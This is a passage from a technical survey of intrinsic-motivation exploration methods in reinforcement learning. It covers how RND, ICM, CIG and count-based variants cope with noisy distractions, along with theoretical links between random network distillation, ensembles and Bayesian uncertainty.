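Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, tested RND and ICM in agents that learn a model of their environment and practise on imagined sequences of 15 steps. The agents received no reward from the environment. In three MiniGrid tasks, an otherwise useless action randomly recoloured the floor or an orb. The success rates of RND and ICM fell to almost zero in all three.

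Ensemble disagreement still solved the tasks, as did the researchers' own method, conditional information gain (CIG). CIG also starts from the disagreement of an ensemble, but subtracts the part that earlier steps in the same imagined sequence already account for. If two consecutive steps reveal the same uncertainty in the models, the second gets a much smaller reward. This discourages the agent from planning to visit the same uncertain region repeatedly.

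Without noise, APT, which rewards an agent for seeing varied states, succeeded about twice as often as CIG in the hardest of the three mazes. With noise, APT almost never succeeded. EME showed the same pattern in Space Invaders, where it led on the clean task but was among the methods most vulnerable to noise.

In one task, a simulated four-legged robot explored a maze and could change the colours of the walls with one of its controls. ICM explored well without this noise but hardly explored with it. RND also failed with the noise, but it had stalled early in the maze without noise too, so its failure can't be attributed to the colours.

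RND did better in a puzzle where a robot arm presses nine buttons, each of which switches its own light and those of its neighbours. Pressing the centre button also randomly changed the arm's appearance. RND kept most of its coverage, while ICM lost a moderate amount. The noise was harder to exploit because the arm had to reach a particular button, and pressing it also changed the puzzle. An agent that pressed it to change the arm's appearance would still have seen new arrangements of lights.

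The maze with the orb is harder to reconcile with the one-hot calculation. Only one object changed colour, so the predictor should have learned the variants quickly unless there were many colours. A possible explanation is that RND received the learned model's internal state in these experiments, not the images. That state changes as the model trains, so the same scene could reach the target network in different forms.

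### Which noise each method resists

The table covers typical cases. "Few outcomes" means the agent sees every outcome many times during training, and "many outcomes" means most are new to it. The aleatoric mapping agent uses variance subtraction.

| Noise | Method | Does it hold? | Why | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | ICM | Mostly | Its features can leave out what the agent does not affect | Tested with white noise in VizDoom |
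| Passive | RND | Only if the predictor generalises or there are few outcomes | Each new frame is a new input | Tested; held with moving blocks, failed with flickering walls |
| Passive | Variance subtraction | Yes, after a delay | The predicted variance cancels the error | Tested on digits, inferred for exploring agents |
| Passive | Learning progress | Yes | The forward model stops improving on noise | Tested with a noisy wall in a 3D maze |
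| Action-triggered, few outcomes | ICM | No | The noise helps to identify the action, so the features keep it | Tested with a ball that changes colour |
| Action-triggered, few outcomes | RND | Mostly | The predictor soon learns every outcome | Tested at room edges in Montezuma's Revenge; the orb maze may be an exception |
| Action-triggered, few outcomes | Variance subtraction | Probably | The error and the variance cancel, as for the coin | Inferred |
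| Action-triggered, few outcomes | Learning progress | Probably | The average bonus falls to zero, as for the coin | Inferred |
| Action-triggered, many outcomes | ICM | No | The features keep the noise, and its error never disappears | Tested in Mario, Space Invaders, MountainCar and MiniGrid |
| Action-triggered, many outcomes | RND | Usually not | The predictor has to learn each new picture | Tested in the same environments; held in the button puzzle |
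| Action-triggered, many outcomes | Variance subtraction | Sometimes | It depends on λ and on how well the variance estimate generalises | Tested; held in Mario, lost most of its coverage in MountainCar |
| Action-triggered, many outcomes | Learning progress | Mostly | New pictures bring no lasting improvement in prediction | Tested, but only by its inventors |

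## What the distillation error measures, and later variants, 2018 to 2026

RND's bonus resembles a visit count because it falls as an agent returns to a state. It also resembles an estimate of uncertainty because it is large where the predictor has had little data. Lobel and colleagues call it hard to interpret because it is an unnormalised distance between the outputs of two networks, and it shrinks at a rate nobody can state in advance. Theorists have since partly explained what the bonus measures, and two later methods change the training labels so that the network's output measures how often a state has been visited.

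### Predicting a function that is always zero

In the 2018 paper, Burda and colleagues interpreted the distillation error by drawing on work with ensembles, in which several networks start from different random weights and train separately on the same problem. The spread of the networks' predictions serves as a measure of uncertainty, as it does in the ensemble-disagreement bonus.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that this can fail when an agent needs it, before the environment has given any reward. Every network in the ensemble may then learn to predict zero everywhere, including places the agent has never visited, so the spread is zero and gives the agent no reason to explore.

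They fixed this by giving each network f in the ensemble its own prior function p, a second network whose random weights never change. The prediction is f(x) + p(x), and training adjusts only f. Where there are data, f learns to cancel p, so the ensemble's predictions agree. Elsewhere, f has not been trained to cancel p, so the predictions differ.

If every training label is zero, each f has to learn −p, the negative of a fixed random network. Apart from the sign, this is RND. Burda and colleagues treat each output of the RND networks as one member of an ensemble whose members share most of their weights. The mean squared error over the outputs then estimates the ensemble's variance, which is its uncertainty about a function that is always zero.

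That is an odd thing for an agent to be uncertain about. Osband and colleagues instead used an ensemble of networks that predict future reward. At the start of each episode, their agent picks one network at random and follows its predictions until the episode ends. They also warn that novelty and uncertainty about reward can differ even in a linear problem. Suppose the reward for an action (x₁, x₂) is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ plus noise of variance 1, and the agent has tried (1, 0) and (0, 1) a hundred times each. It has never tried (1, 1), so a bonus based on exact counts is as large as possible for that action. But the agent's estimate of the action's reward has a variance of only 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

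RND with linear networks would handle this case well, because a predictor that has learned both weights has also learned their sum. But RND can't distinguish new observations that are relevant to the reward from those that aren't.

### An upper bound on a Bayesian's uncertainty

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the functions that might be true, and uses data to turn it into a posterior. Osband and colleagues proved that their recipe produces exact samples from the posterior for linear models with Gaussian noise, provided training also adds random noise to the labels and penalises large weights. They extend this result to neural networks only by analogy.

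The link between posterior variance and visit counts depends on noise in the labels. With one-hot states, a prior variance of 1 and label noise of variance 1, the posterior variance at a state after n visits is 1/(n + 1), which is almost the inverse of the visit count, because the noise averages out only over many visits. RND's labels contain no noise, so a single visit reveals the target's output for that state exactly, and a Bayesian's uncertainty about it would be zero from then on.

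In 2020, Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues, in *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks*, proved that uncertainty estimates obtained from random priors never fall below the posterior uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian algorithm, and that they converge to zero as data accumulate. A short calculation makes the bound plausible. Suppose that a Bayesian with the same data would give the target's output at some input a mean m and a variance v. If the predictor outputs h, its expected squared error is

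v + (h − m)².

The second term can't be negative, so poor training can raise the average error over random targets above v but never lower it below v. With a single target, one output may still match by chance.

The bound depends on the prior through v, and the target's architecture sets that prior, so the bound can hold even in the cases where RND's error was too low far from the data. If a target sees only 3 by 3 patches of on-off cells, for example, a Bayesian who knows this would also be certain about every new screen after seeing all 512 possible patches. RND's average error is no lower than that Bayesian's uncertainty, which may be far too low to drive exploration. Ciosek and colleagues report that random priors outperformed deep ensembles, though on computer vision tasks rather than with exploring agents.

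### Infinitely wide networks

In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced the bound with equalities, but assumed infinitely wide networks. Such networks are easier to analyse because a training step on an input a changes the output at another input x in proportion to a fixed function Θ(x, a), the neural tangent kernel. In a network of ordinary width, the kernel changes during training.

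Suppose the predictor trains on a single state a until its error there is zero. Let ε₀ be the difference between predictor and target before training. At any other state x, the error ends up as

ε(x) = ε₀(x) − [Θ(x, a) / Θ(a, a)] ε₀(a).

In the earlier example of two overlapping frames, A = (1, 0) and B = (0.8, 0.6), both networks were linear, so the kernel is the overlap between the two vectors and the ratio in brackets is 0.8. Training on A lowers the average squared error on B from 1 to 0.36, as before.

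A network in an ensemble follows the same equation, with its own initial output in place of ε₀ and an extra term for the labels. The extra term is the same for every network, so it doesn't change the spread of their predictions. RND's ε₀ is the difference between the outputs of two independent random networks, so it has twice the variance of one network's output. The variance of an infinite ensemble is therefore half of RND's expected squared error, which on frame B is 0.18.

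Zanger and colleagues also proved a version for a finite number of outputs. If RND has K outputs, half its mean squared error has the same probability distribution as the variance across K + 1 separately trained networks. This is a scaled chi-squared distribution with a standard deviation of √(2/K) times its mean, which is 141 percent of the mean for one output and about 6 percent for 512. A single pair of networks with many outputs can therefore replace a large, compute-intensive ensemble.

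Ordinary RND does not in general match a Bayesian posterior, because it involves two different kernels. One, κ, describes how the outputs of an untrained network vary together across inputs, and Θ describes how training spreads from one input to another. The posterior formula needs the same kernel in both roles. Zanger and colleagues noticed that κ equals the part of Θ that comes from the network's last layer. They therefore designed a target that supplies the rest,

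g(x) = ∇u(x) · ψ,

where ∇u(x) is the gradient of the untrained predictor's output with respect to its weights, and ψ is a vector of random numbers with zeros in the positions for the last layer. The initial error then has covariance κ + (Θ − κ) = Θ. After training, the error of each output is a random draw from the posterior, centred on zero. Adding one such error to an estimate of the posterior mean gives a sample of a whole plausible function, which an agent could follow for an episode in the way that Osband and colleagues' agent follows one network.

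Zanger and colleagues ran their numerical test on a small regression problem with 10 training points and 5,000 test points. They compared 512 separate networks to one RND model with 512 outputs. The disagreement between the two shrank sharply as the networks grew wider, and the trend was already visible at widths used in practice. The test did not include an exploring agent.

### Visited states and new states

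The proofs assume infinitely wide networks and a fixed dataset, with training that uses all the data at once, takes infinitesimally small steps, and runs to convergence. None of these conditions holds when an agent learns to play a game. Zanger and colleagues leave open how far the equivalence holds for networks of finite width, which learn new features as they train, and for data that change as the agent explores.

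The assumption of convergence matters most for visit counts. A converged predictor has zero error on every state in its data, whether the agent visited that state once or a thousand times, so the error does not measure the number of visits. In the one-hot example, each visit multiplied the bonus by 0.81 only because training was unfinished. The equations for infinitely wide networks also give an exponential decline before convergence.

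On states the agent has never seen, RND's bonus therefore reflects uncertainty about an arbitrary function, and the theorems describe how that uncertainty depends on the data. On states the agent has visited, the bonus mostly reflects how much training the predictor still needs, so it would disappear sooner if the predictor learned faster. To keep the bonus from disappearing too quickly, Burda and colleagues trained the predictor on only a quarter of the experience from 128 parallel games.

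Despite the equivalence with ensembles, a television with many channels can still distract an RND agent, because the uncertainty about each new picture is real even though resolving it is of no use to the agent. The theorem also does not imply that RND will perform as well in noise as ensemble disagreement did in MiniGrid. The ensembles in those tests predicted the next observation from the current observation and the action, whereas the theorem concerns ensembles that receive the same input as RND.

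### Counting with coin flips

Lobel and colleagues found a way to make a network's output measure how often a state has been visited, even after training converges. Each time the agent visits a state, their method flips a fair coin and stores the state with the result, +1 or −1, as its label. A network then learns to predict the label from the state. Because the same state can receive different labels, the network can't predict them all, and the output with the lowest squared error is the average of that state's labels.

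After n visits, that average is z = (c₁ + … + cₙ)/n. In the square of the sum, each product of two different flips averages zero and each of the n squared flips is 1, so

E[z²] = n/n² = 1/n.

After 25 visits, the expected square is 0.04, and its square root gives a bonus of 0.2, the same as 1/√25.

A single coin gives an unreliable estimate because, after two visits, its average is zero half the time, which would make the state look very familiar. The method therefore flips 20 coins per visit, squares each coin's average, and takes the mean of the 20 squares. For a state with 25 visits, the estimate of 0.04 then has a standard deviation of about 0.012. Lobel and colleagues proved that no other distribution of labels with mean 0 and variance 1 gives a less noisy estimate.

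RND gives a state the same label at every visit, so further training on old visits shrinks the bonus. With coin-flip labels, further training brings the output closer to the true average, which makes the count more accurate. But the agent has to keep the old visits, because the network can forget a familiar state that drops out of the stored data, and the state then looks new again. For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers stored up to 20 million visits and reserved 160 gigabytes of memory, ten times as much as for their other experiments.

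The network's output tends to be close to zero for states it has never trained on, which would imply an enormous visit count. To correct this, Lobel and colleagues add a fixed random prior function, as Osband and colleagues did, and scale it so that a new state starts with a bonus of about 1.

To check that the prior alone was not responsible for the accurate bonuses, Lobel and colleagues replaced all the coin flips with zeros. By Burda and colleagues' argument, a network that learns to cancel a random prior on zero labels is doing RND's task. In a grid of 42 by 42 cells, states that the agent had visited more than once received almost no bonus. States visited exactly once split into a high-bonus group and a low-bonus group, and they think the low-bonus states had already been used in training. These results are close to what the theory of converged networks predicts, although the training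 scheme favours rare states and may have made the drop in bonus steeper than in ordinary RND.

More accurate counts helped on some tasks and made little difference on others. In the grid world without randomness, the coin-flip agent performed about as well as RND. It outperformed RND on six of the nine tasks in which a simulated robot arm pushes, slides or lifts objects, and tied on one. It also outperformed RND on four of five other tasks, in which a four-legged robot crosses a maze or a robot hand manipulates objects, with the largest leads on the two hardest. The researchers ran each robot task nine times.

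On Montezuma's Revenge, with 200 million frames and the usual sticky actions, it scored about the same as RND and pseudo-counts. It did better than RND when actions were more likely to repeat. This fits the statistical argument for a bonus that fades as slowly as 1/√n.

### Many random targets

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, criticize RND on two grounds. Before training, some states already have a much larger bonus than others, although all are equally new. After long training, the bonuses do not match how often each state occurs in the data.

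Distributional RND uses several fixed random targets, ten in most experiments. Each time a state comes up, the method chooses one target at random and trains the predictor to copy its output. As with coin flips, the predictor's best output is the average of the target outputs drawn so far. The method then combines two bonuses.

The first is the squared distance between the predictor's output and μ, the average output of all N targets. For linear networks whose weights have variance σ², its expected value before training is

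(1 + 1/N) σ² ‖x‖².

Going from one target to ten lowers the factor from 2 to 1.1, which shrinks the gap between any two states' initial bonuses but leaves their ratio unchanged. An input vector twice as long still gets four times the bonus, however many targets there are. Yang and colleagues conclude that the initial bonuses become more even, but the method normalises bonuses before using them, so only the ratio matters. This calculation therefore can't explain the improvement they measured.

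They measured it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The states were points in a square, and the results are averages over 100 random datasets.

| Comparison | RND | Distributional RND |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, with equal bonuses everywhere | 0.038 | 0.007 |
| After training, with 1/√n | 0.095 | 0.048 |

The improvement before training is large. After training, the reported spread is about 0.04 for both methods, so their results overlap considerably.

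The second bonus estimates a count. For a single output, let f̂ be the predictor's output and B the average of the targets' squared outputs. Yang and colleagues prove that

(f̂² − μ²) / (B − μ²)

has an expected value of 1/n, and they use its square root as the bonus. The estimate can be very noisy. Suppose there are two targets, whose outputs for some state are 1 and 3, so that μ = 2 and B = 5. After four visits the expected value is 0.25, but a predictor output of 2.5 gives 2.25, and an output of 1.5 gives −1.75, which has no real square root. Averaging over many outputs reduces the noise, and so does a μ close to zero. With coin flips μ is exactly zero, and the estimate can never be negative.

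The total bonus weights the first part by 0.9 and the second, the count, by 0.1. The two start out at a similar size, but the first falls much faster and ends up about a hundred times smaller, so the count comes to make up most of the bonus even though the weights stay fixed.

Yang and colleagues combined the bonus with PPO and ran it five times on each of three Atari games, Montezuma's Revenge, Gravitar and Venture. It learned faster than RND and reached higher final scores. It also led on most of the robot arm and hand tasks, though not clearly on one that involves turning a pen. The researchers also tested the coin-flip method, but without the stored visits and prioritised sampling of the original, because PPO discards old experience. Their results therefore do not show which of the two methods is better.

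The most detailed scores come from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't explore. The bonus becomes a penalty that keeps the agent from choosing actions unlike those in the data. The table gives average normalised scores over ten runs. ReBRAC is a strong rival method.

| Tasks | RND penalty | Distributional RND penalty | ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
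| 18 datasets of simulated walking and running | 82.6 | 86.0 | 81.2 |
| 6 maze datasets | 60.9 | 76.0 | 76.8 |

The conditions of the 2026 proofs are also much closer to a fixed dataset than to an exploring agent's experience. A gain on a fixed dataset is good evidence that the new penalty better separates familiar from unfamiliar actions, but weaker evidence that it improves exploration.

### Noise, other targets and language models

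Neither group reports a test with a noisy television. The noise in Lobel and colleagues' experiments affected the agent's actions, by substituting random ones or repeating the previous one, but didn't change the images. Even an exact count would give the full bonus to a photograph the agent has never seen. If the television has only a few channels, accurate counting may prolong the distraction, because 1/√n fades more slowly than the RND bonus in the one-hot example. Bonuses elsewhere also fade more slowly, so the net effect on an agent is hard to predict without a test.

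Other variants also change what the predictor has to copy. Self-supervised network distillation (2023) trains the target network instead of leaving it random. A trained target could produce more useful features, but if it keeps changing, the labels for familiar states also change, and those states can regain a bonus. Random distribution distillation (2025) draws the target's output for a state from a normal distribution, so the label varies from visit to visit, as it does with coin flips.

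When RND is applied to language models instead of games, the choice of input matters as much as the choice of target. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* uses a vector of internal activations as the input, so two answers with different wording but nearly identical activations count as almost the same state. Training the predictor on one answer therefore removes most of the bonus for the other.
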